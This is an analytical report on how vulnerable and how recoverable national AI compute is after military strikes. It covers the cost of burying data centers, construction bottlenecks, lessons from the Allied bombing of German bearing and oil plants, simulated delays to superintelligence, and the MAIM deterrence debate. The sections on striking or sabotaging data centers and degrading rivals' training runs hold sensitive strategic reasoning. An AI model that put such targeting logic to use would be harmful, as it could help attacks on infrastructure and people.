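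The first gigawatt of the UAE's planned AI campus will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026) cites an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend that puts the average cost of data center construction in the Middle East at $9.93 per watt. At that rate, a gigawatt of buildings, power systems and cooling would cost about $10 billion, leaving about $20 billion for chips and other computing equipment.

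If burial tripled the cost of construction and left the price of chips unchanged, a one-gigawatt campus would cost $50 billion instead of $30 billion. Construction would have to cost 28 times as much as on the surface to bring the total to $300 billion. A five-gigawatt campus with triple the construction cost would come to $250 billion, including the $150 billion it would have cost on the surface. The estimate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore plausible for a campus of several gigawatts but looks high for a single gigawatt.

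The delay could cost as much as the extra construction. An American data center takes about 24 months to begin operating, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment paper that modeled data center finances. Taking three to five times as long would mean six to ten years, a delay of at least four years. The paper estimates that a one-year delay costs about $550 million for a 100-megawatt site. If the loss grows in proportion to size and time, a four-year delay to a gigawatt site would cost $22 billion, slightly more than the extra $20 billion for construction.

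A country that buried all its new sites would delay its whole construction program by at least four years. No attack in the ten-site example caused a delay that long. Burying only a few sites would avoid most of the delay but leave most of the country's compute exposed.

### Existing underground data centers

Underground data centers have existed for decades. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes several. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof runs one called Pionen about 100 feet below Stockholm, in a civil defense bunker from 1943, and is converting a Second World War bunker in Gothenburg into another. In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the records company Iron Mountain has a data center and a large archive in a limestone mine that closed in the early 1950s.

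Most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters, so their owners didn't have to excavate. Miller still calls the approach expensive and unsuitable for some places. A frontier developer would need far more room. The Indiana campus that Anthropic uses had 18 operational buildings by October 2026, and few old mines are likely to offer that much suitable space near a gigawatt of electricity.

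Heat is the other difficulty. The mine at Boyers stays between 53 and 55 degrees Fahrenheit, which is ideal for storing documents, but an AI campus would soon warm the rock around it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, compares the heat from one AI server rack to that of 30 gas boilers. In a day, a gigawatt of computing gives off enough heat to warm about 4 million cubic meters of limestone by 10 degrees Celsius. The operator must carry that heat to the open air or a large body of water, so some cooling equipment has to stay outside the bunker.

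Electricity also has to come from outside. A gas plant beside the bunker would not rely on distant power lines, but it would need air, an exhaust and fuel. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating capacity for each gigawatt the data center uses. Fiber connections must also reach the surface.

Burial therefore protects the chips better than it keeps them running. After an attack, the owner might have every chip intact but no electricity, and the recovery time would depend on repairs to the equipment outside. Saving the chips is still a large benefit, since computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost in the Emirati example. The country would regain its capacity once power and cooling returned, without buying new chips.

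### The Emirati plan

The UAE is considering burying only part of its project. Officials originally planned a single five-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. In a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, four people familiar with the project said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground. Officials are also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

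The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead largely as planned, with changes to protect it from air attack. Likely measures across the project include interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

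If the country spreads five gigawatts equally over five distant sites, losing one removes 20 percent of the project's capacity, while losing a single large campus would remove all of it. But each site needs its own power connection, staff and defenses. Building underground may also lead to shortages. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai might put parts of its new main airport underground too, so the two projects could compete for tunneling crews.

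Protection on the surface could be much cheaper than burial. If concrete, backup systems and defenses added 20 percent to construction costs, they would add $2 billion to the $30 billion first phase. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insuring the whole first phase at that rate would cost $1.5 billion. Spending $2 billion on protection would save the owner money if it avoided two such payments. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover, so the owner might not be able to insure the whole site at any price.

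### A vault for weights

A vault for weights avoids nearly all of these problems. The 14 TB training state of a trillion-parameter model fits on a few drives, which need no electricity in storage. Owners need only a small, dry, cool and secure room, which they can rent in an existing mine or bunker. Burying copies costs very little compared with training the model, so an owner could use several vaults in different regions.

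Running the model underground takes more equipment, but still little compared with a campus. A single AI cabinet draws at most 250 kilowatts, a four-thousandth of a gigawatt, which a protected generator and a modest cooling system could support. With this setup, a government could keep an important model available to a small number of users through a long power failure. The cabinet would add almost nothing to national capacity or to a training run.

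### From cleared land to a working cluster

Building a data center involves several jobs that can happen at the same time:

1. The developer secures land, permits and a source of power, and orders the equipment that takes longest to make.
2. Crews clear the site and build the first halls while factories make transformers, cooling equipment and chips.
3. The utility completes the grid connection, or the developer installs generators on the site.
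4. Technicians bring in the chips, connect the network and test the cluster.
5. The first hall begins work while construction continues on the others.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long it takes to build a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. The time to first operation ranges from 22 months in the UAE, before any effect of the war, to 42 months in Germany. It is 34 months in Britain and 40 in South Korea. In every country, the model adds 12 months before the whole site is running. The estimates start at a project's announcement or the beginning of construction, so they exclude most of the earlier planning and permitting.

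Construction times vary widely between projects. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, powered up in 13 months. The company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

Access to power usually determines when a site opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US site takes 18 months to start operating if it generates its own power and 30 months if it waits for the grid. The projects they examined averaged 13 and 25 months, but they set their estimates higher because connection queues are growing and the sample probably favors unusually fast projects.

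Because much of the work happens in parallel, speeding up one part may save no time. In an illustrative schedule, the halls take 12 months, the transformers 15 and the grid connection 27. Installing the chips takes another 3 months once all of these are ready, so the site opens after 30 months. Finishing the halls in 6 months would not change that. If the developer gets generators within 14 months instead of waiting for the grid connection, the site opens after 18 months, because the transformers are then the slowest item.

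The next table gives recent evidence on the main shortages.

| Item | Situation in 2025–26 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Delivery takes one to two years | *Establishing Special Compute Zones* |
| Large gas turbines | The largest maker is reportedly sold out beyond 2030 | IFP |
| American grid connection | About 30 months to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 | IEA |
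| Installing delivered chips | Weeks to three months | CoreWeave |

*Establishing Special Compute Zones* reports that transformer delivery times have risen two- to fourfold in five years and that manufacturers often build transformers for a particular project. A developer therefore can't always take a unit meant for another site. The turbine maker in the table is GE Vernova, according to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is always faster. The 18-month estimate assumes smaller turbines or piston engines, so it may still hold despite a shortage of the largest turbines.

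More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power plants, storage and data centers, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. In wartime, a government could also move a data center to the front of the queue, but the developer would still have to wait for its transformers.

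The shortages have not eased. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tighter supplies of turbines, transformers and advanced chips over the previous year. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency's November 2026 World Energy Outlook listed slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as limits on growth. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins processors to their memory, so a shortage of packaging or memory can hold up finished AI chips even when there are enough processors.

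Chips normally arrive at the end of construction because they are the most expensive part of the site and produce no revenue until it has power, so their late arrival doesn't mean they caused the delay. They could delay rebuilding after an attack that destroyed many chips but left much of the power equipment working.

### Repairing, diverting chips or starting again

An owner who repairs a damaged site already has the land, the permits and usually the grid connection. If the power equipment survives, the owner avoids the wait for a grid connection, the slowest part of many new projects, but still has to repair the buildings and replace the chips. If the transformers are destroyed and there are no spares, delivery alone may take one to two years. Repairing buildings can also be slow. The AWS sites in the UAE are still under repair after eight and a half months.

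Another option is to divert chips that manufacturers have promised to other buyers. An owner with an empty hall that has power and cooling could have them running within weeks or months of delivery. For a developer trying to save a training run, this may be the fastest way to get replacement machines. National capacity benefits only if the chips come from abroad or would otherwise have had to wait for power, because taking them from another project in the same country moves the shortage to that project.

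New chips could also replace older ones at surviving sites. If the new chips did twice as much work per watt, a country that lost half its sites could regain its earlier capacity by refitting all the others, without any new power supply. But it would need a very large number of chips, and many halls would need new cooling. The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers rose eleven-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold increase by 2027.

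Building from scratch takes longest, but it lets the owner choose a safer site, whereas repairs return the equipment to a place the attacker already knows. After a campus is destroyed, the power plants that supplied it may have spare electricity, which makes building nearby attractive. A distant site would be better protected from the next attack but might have to wait for a new power connection.

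| Option | Main advantage | Likely cause of delay | Time to first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, power equipment intact | Keeps the grid connection | Buildings or chips | Months, if chips are available |
| Repair, transformers destroyed | Keeps the land and permits | Transformers | One to two years without spares |
| Divert ordered chips | Uses a hall that is ready | Agreement with the original buyer | Weeks to three months after delivery |
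| New American site | Free choice of location | Power | 18 to 30 months |

A site begun after the attack is unlikely to help a country restore 80 percent of its capacity within six months. The country in the ten-site example passed that test only because projects begun before the attack kept adding chips. For the first year and a half, national recovery would depend on unfinished sites, repairs and chips already on order. Protecting half-built campuses and stored equipment may therefore be as useful as protecting some finished campuses.

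Higher spending can't remove every delay. The AI boom is already increasing competition for power, labor, cooling systems and specialist equipment, according to MEED's *AI data centre boom strains the foundations of construction* (2026). A government could take equipment from ordinary data centers and give it to the most important ones. If many countries were rebuilding at once, they would be bidding for the same factories' output.

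### German ball bearings

In the Second World War, Allied air forces tried to cripple the German economy by attacking a few essential industries. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey then studied captured company records and questioned German officials to find out how well this worked. Its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) describes very different results for ball bearings and oil.

Almost every military machine with moving parts needed bearings, and about half of Germany's came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. American bombers struck the plants in August 1943, and their September output was 35 percent of the level before the raid. A second raid in October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

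Germany used the pause to recover. The government gave one official unlimited priority for workers and materials, and factories moved some production elsewhere. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. The machines had also suffered much less damage than the factory buildings. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its pre-raid level despite further attacks. The survey found no evidence that the campaign had measurably affected essential war production.

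Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the pause in the raids had saved the bearing industry. The record only partly supports him. Output recovered even after bombers returned in February 1944, but by then Germany had had four months to spread out the work. The case is good evidence that an industry with stocks and time can survive a few severe raids, but it doesn't show that bearings were a poor target for an attacker able to keep striking.

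### German oil

Oil was scarce in Germany throughout the war, and the country depended heavily on plants that made synthetic fuel, mainly from coal. These plants were its only source of aviation gasoline. They were producing an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the main attacks began in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. It recovered somewhat in November and December but stayed far below its earlier level for the rest of the war.

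The plants were not especially hard to repair. At Leuna, the largest, several thousand workers restored partial production about 10 days after the first raid. But the bombers kept coming back, and the survey's figures show successive recoveries getting weaker.

| Attack on Leuna in 1944 | Recovery |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Partial production after about 10 days |
| May 28 | 75% of capacity by early July |
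| July 7 | 53% by July 19 |
| July 20 | 35% by July 27 |
| July 28–29, then five more raids by October 7 | Closed until October 14, then 28% by November 20 |

The plant suffered 22 attacks and ran at an average of 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. It had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of antiaircraft guns in Europe. As many as 350,000 people, many of them forced laborers, worked to repair and disperse Germany's fuel industry and build underground plants. Germany started the underground plants too late to finish them before the war ended.

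Fuel reserves sustained the German army and air force only briefly. Consumption exceeded production from May 1944, and within six months Germany had nearly exhausted its reserves. The air force cut pilot training for lack of fuel. The fuel factories never had long enough to recover, whereas a stock of bearings could last until the bearing factories did.

The importance of the interval between attacks is easy to calculate. Suppose each attack stops a site completely, repairs take R days and attacks come every T days, where T is longer than R. The site then works for this share of the time:

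working time = 1 − R/T

If repairs take 60 days, one attack a year leaves the site working 84 percent of the time. An attack every 90 days leaves it working 33 percent of the time, and an attack every 60 days keeps it closed. The real figures would probably be worse, because repairs at Leuna became less complete as damage accumulated.

### Applying the German cases to AI

Like a fuel plant, an AI campus is large and can't move, and all its halls may depend on the same power supply. An attacker who can return before repairs finish could keep it closed without destroying every chip. Air defenses can therefore be valuable even if they fail to stop the first attack. At Schweinfurt, heavy losses kept the attackers away for months, and Germany used that time to rebuild.

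The number of raids on Leuna is a poor guide to the number needed today. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of them, according to the survey, while modern missiles and drones are far more accurate. But the Allies could keep attacking for a year, which many modern attackers could not do. Comparing the two industries is more useful, because the same air forces attacked both with similar weapons.

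Chips differ from both bearings and fuel. Germany burned its fuel, but an installed chip can work for years. A halt in chip production, which some published simulations include, would stop a country's compute from growing long before it made the existing stock unusable. Destroying data centers removes part of that stock immediately. Computing time can't be stored, so a campus loses a day of work for every day it spends without power.

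Germany had stocks of bearings, but few owners of AI compute can afford to keep chips in reserve. The nearest substitute is chips awaiting delivery or installation. Those chips already have buyers, and using them would delay other projects.

Substitution works better for inference than for training. An inference service can switch to older chips or a smaller model and keep running, with slower or worse answers. A frontier training run has fewer options, and moving it to another manufacturer's chips would require new software work, much as German engineers had to redesign machines to use different bearings.

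A data center would also be harder to disperse after an attack than a bearing factory was. German manufacturers could move surviving machine tools into other buildings and begin work again. Few other halls could power and cool AI servers, since by 2027 a single rack could draw as much at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA. An owner who plans to move surviving servers therefore has to prepare the other halls before the attack. Servers may also survive less often than machine tools did. In the Gulf, water from firefighting added to the damage inside data centers.

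Transformers may be the most practical equipment to keep in reserve. They last for decades and do not become outdated as quickly as chips, and a spare could remove a wait of one to two years at a site that still has its grid connection. Many transformers are custom-built, but an operator with several campuses could use the same design at all of them and store a few spares far from any site.

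## Simulated strikes on national compute

In 1944, repeated raids kept German fuel plants closed, while a pause in raids let the bearing factories recover. A simulation published in 2026 compared single and repeated attacks on AI compute in the United States and China to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The simulation was a response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the paper argues that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will prevent it, by force if necessary. Such a threat is weak if the rival can recover within months.

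### Effective compute

Attacks destroy chips, but AI progress also depends on how well developers use their chips. Effective compute accounts for both. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, defines it as software multiplied by physical compute. In its example, one calculation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

A new training method that reaches the same ability with half the calculations doubles the effective compute of every chip that runs it. A country that lost 90 percent of its chips would therefore regain its earlier effective compute if its software became ten times as efficient, without any new chips.

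### How the simulation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a milestone, stated as the effective compute needed to train a certain AI model. One milestone is an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and another is superintelligence.
2. Forecast each country's physical compute without an attack. The world total comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean. Epoch AI's data provide estimates of each country's share and how it is divided among sites.
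3. Forecast software progress with a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More compute means faster software progress, because developers can run more experiments and more AI research assistants.
4. Remove some of the compute and find the new date at which the country reaches the milestone. The difference between the two dates is the delay.

A loss of chips immediately reduces the country's physical compute and later slows its software progress. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, but the author lowers this to 9 percent by the time of the attack, expecting tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.

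### Four kinds of loss

The simplest case is a single attack that destroys 50 to 90 percent of existing compute. Even at 90 percent, the attack delays the milestone very little, because the country soon adds more compute than it lost. This is the same shrinking delay calculated earlier for the ten-site country.

Losing chip production instead of existing compute causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The delay peaks when the attack comes years before the milestone, when most of the necessary chips do not yet exist. Losing both adds little to the peak, but the delay stays long even when the attack comes late. The longest delays occur when the attacker destroys 90 percent of existing compute, cuts chip production and then destroys 90 percent of new compute every month.

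The ten-site country shows the same pattern. Its compute was due to double every year. The table shows how late it reaches the stock of compute needed for a milestone, assuming that losing chip production cuts all later additions by 90 percent and that software does not improve.

| Loss | Milestone was 6 months away | Milestone was 1 year away | Milestone was 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |
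| 90% of additions | 22 months | 30 months | 38 months |
| Both | 40 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| Both, and 90% of what is still added | 79 months | 79 months | 80 months |

A milestone three years away requires eight times the present stock of chips, so a single attack destroys only 11 percent of the chips the country needs. Lost production matters far more in that case because seven-eighths of the necessary chips have yet to be made. If the milestone is six months away, the country already has 71 percent of the chips it needs.

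These delays are longer than the simulation's, partly because the example leaves out software progress and assumes the chip factories are never rebuilt. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that the effective compute used for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, losing 90 percent of it sets a country back one year, compared with 40 months if compute only doubles every year.

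### One to five years, or at most three

The author says extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years. But none of the simulated attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

The two figures are consistent because the three-year limit applies only to late attacks. An earlier loss of chip production can cause a longer delay, which probably accounts for the upper end of the range. The range is a rule of thumb for large attacks, so one year is not a firm minimum. A single attack on existing sites may cause a shorter delay.

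The three-year limit also depends on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster. If that loop is under way, even a small surviving share of compute can produce rapid progress. Without it, the same attack could cause a longer delay.

### Giving the leading developer what survives

The defending country can also change how it uses its remaining compute. In one version of the simulation, the government gives the leading developer 90 percent of both the surviving compute and any added later. The developer stops serving customers, which had taken 37 percent of its compute, and uses all its compute for AI research and training.

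If the government concentrates the country's chips with the leading developer, this nearly cancels the delay from losing both existing compute and chip production. After a smaller attack, the developer can even have more compute than it would have had without one. An attacker trying to slow the project could therefore speed it up by prompting the government to do this.

Suppose the leading developer has 20 percent of national compute and uses 63 percent of that for research, which is 12.6 percent of the national total. Suppose also that the attack destroys the same share of everyone's compute. All figures in the table are percentages of the country's compute before the attack.

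| Case | Leading developer's research | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 12.6 | 87.4 |
| Half destroyed, no reallocation | 6.3 | 43.7 |
| Half destroyed, with reallocation | 45 | 5 |
| 90% destroyed, no reallocation | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 90% destroyed, with reallocation | 9 | 1 |

If the country loses half its compute, reallocation gives the leading project 3.6 times as much research compute as before, while everyone else loses 94 percent of theirs. The project has the same amount of research compute as before if the attack destroys 86 percent of national compute, and 29 percent less if it destroys 90 percent.

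Reallocation helps less if compute was already concentrated. A leading developer that started with 60 percent of national compute would have used 37.8 percent of the national total for research. After a 90 percent loss, it would have 9 percent of the original total even with reallocation, a drop of 76 percent.

Reallocating chips does not increase national capacity, because the total number of working chips stays the same. A country could fail the test of restoring 80 percent of its compute within six months while its leading project continued almost on schedule. A country with many sites could also pass that test after losing only the site that held its leading project.

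A government therefore has to decide whether to protect the leading project or the country's whole supply of compute. To protect the project, it needs legal authority to take over chips and a plan for using them. Protecting the whole supply means keeping more sites working and rebuilding the others. If the government relies only on taking over chips, companies, hospitals and public agencies could lose nearly all their AI services during a war.

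The paper treats the compute taken from other users as irrelevant to the military. Some of it probably is, but a country under attack might also need AI for cyberdefense, logistics and repairs, and the armed forces may buy those services from the same companies that would lose their chips. Leaving 30 percent of surviving compute for such work instead of 10 percent would reduce the leading project's share by less than a quarter and triple what everyone else has.

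### Whether the surviving chips can do the work

Reallocated chips help only if the leading developer can move its work onto them. Large AI projects use research compute for experiments, AI research assistants and final training runs. The developer can spread experiments and research assistants across many surviving clusters, because most of these jobs don't need every chip to exchange results at each step.

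A final training run is harder to move than experiments because it usually needs fast links between sites and may need new software for another manufacturer's chips. A developer might therefore recover its experiments within days but its largest training run much later.

Reallocation also takes time, though the simulation includes a case where it happens in the same month as the attack. A government would first have to find out which chips still worked, settle who controlled them and give the developer secure access. Agreements made before the war could shorten these steps. They are also the most practical way to test the assumption, since officials could rehearse transferring a few clusters in peacetime.

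The chips also need electricity and cooling. If an attack destroys half of a country's chips and leaves half of the rest without power, only a quarter of the original chips are usable. Repairs could bring the unpowered chips back into use. New chips need powered buildings too, so a steady supply from abroad would not guarantee steady growth in compute.

Researchers and operators have to survive as well. AI research assistants could do some of their work, but only if the assistants' weights survive and someone can restart them. An attack that destroyed every copy of the best model would leave the developer with a weaker assistant or none. The simulation removes only compute. This implicitly assumes that the weights are safe, which is reasonable if the owner keeps well-separated copies.

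Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a proposal to enforce an AI agreement by destroying the data centers of a country that breaks it. According to the paper, if detection takes several days, the country could send its weights and research insights elsewhere just before the attack. It would then have a decisive head start when everyone began to rebuild.

### Whether new compute keeps arriving

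The single-attack result depends on the country keeping to its original construction schedule. The author acknowledges that an attack would probably discourage private investors and insurers, but assumes that the defending government spends whatever is needed. As the ten-site example showed, a one-year halt in additions can cause a longer delay than losing half the existing stock.

Compute growth might slow even in peacetime. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute stock adds a year to lead times. A stock that grows 2.6 times a year takes about 29 months to grow tenfold. If that took a year longer, annual growth would fall to about 2.0 times, and replacing destroyed chips would take longer.

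Epoch AI also notes that developers could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would use up some of the reserve that makes reallocation effective. A developer that already spends nearly all its compute on research would gain little by cutting off its own customers, so its extra compute would have to come from other companies.

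Chip factories also take time to replace. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* is a fictional scenario in which war destroys much of the world's advanced chip production. New factories take more than four years to build even in the most optimistic projections, and compute growth has a hard limit for half a decade. The scenario isn't evidence for those figures, but a planner who used them would expect lost production to cause a much longer delay than one who assumed factories would reopen within a year.

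### How much software can make up for lost chips

Software progress is one of the most uncertain inputs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

If software efficiency triples every year, a country that loses 90 percent of its compute regains its earlier effective compute in 25 months without new chips. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, recovery takes 12 months. But developers achieved those rates while their compute was growing. If running fewer experiments slowed the gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, recovery would take 50 months.

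AI could also speed up software research. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software progress will keep accelerating, at least at first, after AI automates AI research and causes an initial jump. It estimates that developers could then get the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress from software before reaching its limits. These figures involve a lot of guesswork, especially about the limits. If they are roughly right, a country that lost its chips late in the process would still have plenty of room to progress through software.

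Some software improvements work better on large training runs, but the simulation assumes that each improvement helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in much larger ones. Davidson thinks such effects would probably not slow an intelligence explosion much, because of how AI companies are likely to measure their progress.

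An attack is a less favorable case because it forces developers back to smaller runs. Suppose a developer loses 90 percent of its chips, and a method that had multiplied efficiency by 4 multiplies it by only 3 at the smaller scale. Effective compute then falls by 92.5 percent instead of 90 percent. The extra loss is small here, but it would grow if many methods worked poorly on the remaining clusters.

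Better training data may be easier to keep, because a developer can store improved datasets away from its clusters and use them again after an attack. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were far smaller than frontier runs, so the relative gains could differ in a leading project.

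Progress can also come after pretraining, for example from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. A country that could no longer train larger base models might therefore continue to improve its existing ones, though reinforcement learning also needs chips. Ivanov says the result may not apply to closed frontier models.

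*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects more broadly that some AI advances do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so destroying those clusters would hardly prevent them. The simulation includes software progress but measures every milestone in effective compute, so it could overestimate the delay if a new method reached the same abilities with far less compute than expected.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

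Recent data from OpenAI suggest that pretraining is improving much faster than before. In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, analyzed the results for 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

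If the acceleration came from better software, the country could recover faster after losing chips, because it would be quickly increasing what each surviving chip can do. If it came mainly from using more chips in pretraining, an attack could stop the acceleration. A model's loss reflects both effects, so the figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that much of the jump was a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used compute that was already available. On this account, the new rate could slow once the company has caught up. It would be a poor basis for assuming that software will quickly replace destroyed chips for years to come.

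The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used a small test set and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Mowshowitz thinks measurement error could explain the shape of the trend but probably doesn't.

The same data show that pretraining loss misses much of the progress in AI models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress during that time came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and likewise stressed that the measure excludes reinforcement learning. An attack that halted pretraining would therefore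 not necessarily halt progress.

Broader measures of ability have not shown the same break in trend. To explain the gap, METR has hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this, a planner should not assume that a sevenfold acceleration in loss means a sevenfold acceleration in AI research.

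Faster progress would also mean that each month of delay sets the defending country back further. At the recent rate, a country that stopped improving pretraining for six months would miss a 0.078 reduction in loss, which took about three and a half years at the earlier rate. A simulation that reports only the months of delay could therefore show a short delay even when a rival gains a large lead.

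## Strategy papers on which goal to choose

The strike simulations estimated how long an attack would delay a country's AI program. Strategists disagree about whether that delay should be as short as possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want every country's most advanced projects to stay easy to disrupt, while several researchers at RAND want a country's AI industry to be able to absorb an attack. Others worry more about the public services that already rely on AI.

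### Keeping frontier projects vulnerable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would disable a threatening project by secretly degrading its training runs or damaging its data centers, and a government that expects this should be less willing to race for superintelligence on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to critics, say the arrangement needs to last only some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

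Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They also argue that hardening would make a developer much less competitive, and that a state confirms its rivals' worst suspicions if it fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate.

The clearest red line they propose is a large number of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

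Their advice leaves room for some backups, such as an archived model that translates documents, which gives its owner no path to dominance. But the owner of an archived model that can do AI research could use it to restart the forbidden project on other clusters. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one defender of MAIM describes stealing weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. A rival with a stolen copy might feel less need for a physical attack.

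### Whether the threat would work

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sums up their objections, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too poor to justify a war, and there is no obvious moment to strike. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start the conflict that MAIM aims to prevent.

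The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on its goal. Frontier training happens in a few very large data centers, so a few strikes might halt one run. But a government could move its leading project to the surviving sites, as the simulation assumed. To keep the project stopped, an attacker might have to destroy most of the country's compute, in which case the RAND figure of hundreds of targets is more realistic.

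Rehman and colleagues also argue that even a credible threat might not deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its project, which is about the same loss that an attack would cause. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose finishing the project is worth V to the state and stopping is worth nothing. If the state continues, an attack stops the project with probability q and does other harm worth D. Continuing pays on average if:

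(1 − q) × V > q × D

If the attack harms only the project, D is zero and the state gains by continuing unless the attack is certain to succeed. With q = 0.8, D has to exceed a quarter of the project's value to deter the state. If hardening and spare sites cut q to 0.3, D has to exceed 2.3 times the project's value. Resilience therefore weakens MAIM quickly, and an attacker facing a resilient country would have to threaten something much worse than sabotage. An agreement in which both sides slow down would help deterrence by giving the state something to gain from stopping.

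Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the race continues, because it could push a state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. They also say that the danger of war comes from the race, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that red lines don't have to be precise. As an example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining the threshold, and no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid.

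Wildeford and Delaney note that the target can rebuild data centers or move its training. They also thought that governments saw a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable but AI training as normal. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain have weakened that argument. But neither country has nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data center campus in the United States or China would carry a much greater risk of escalation.

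### How a view of sabotage decides the case for hardening

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

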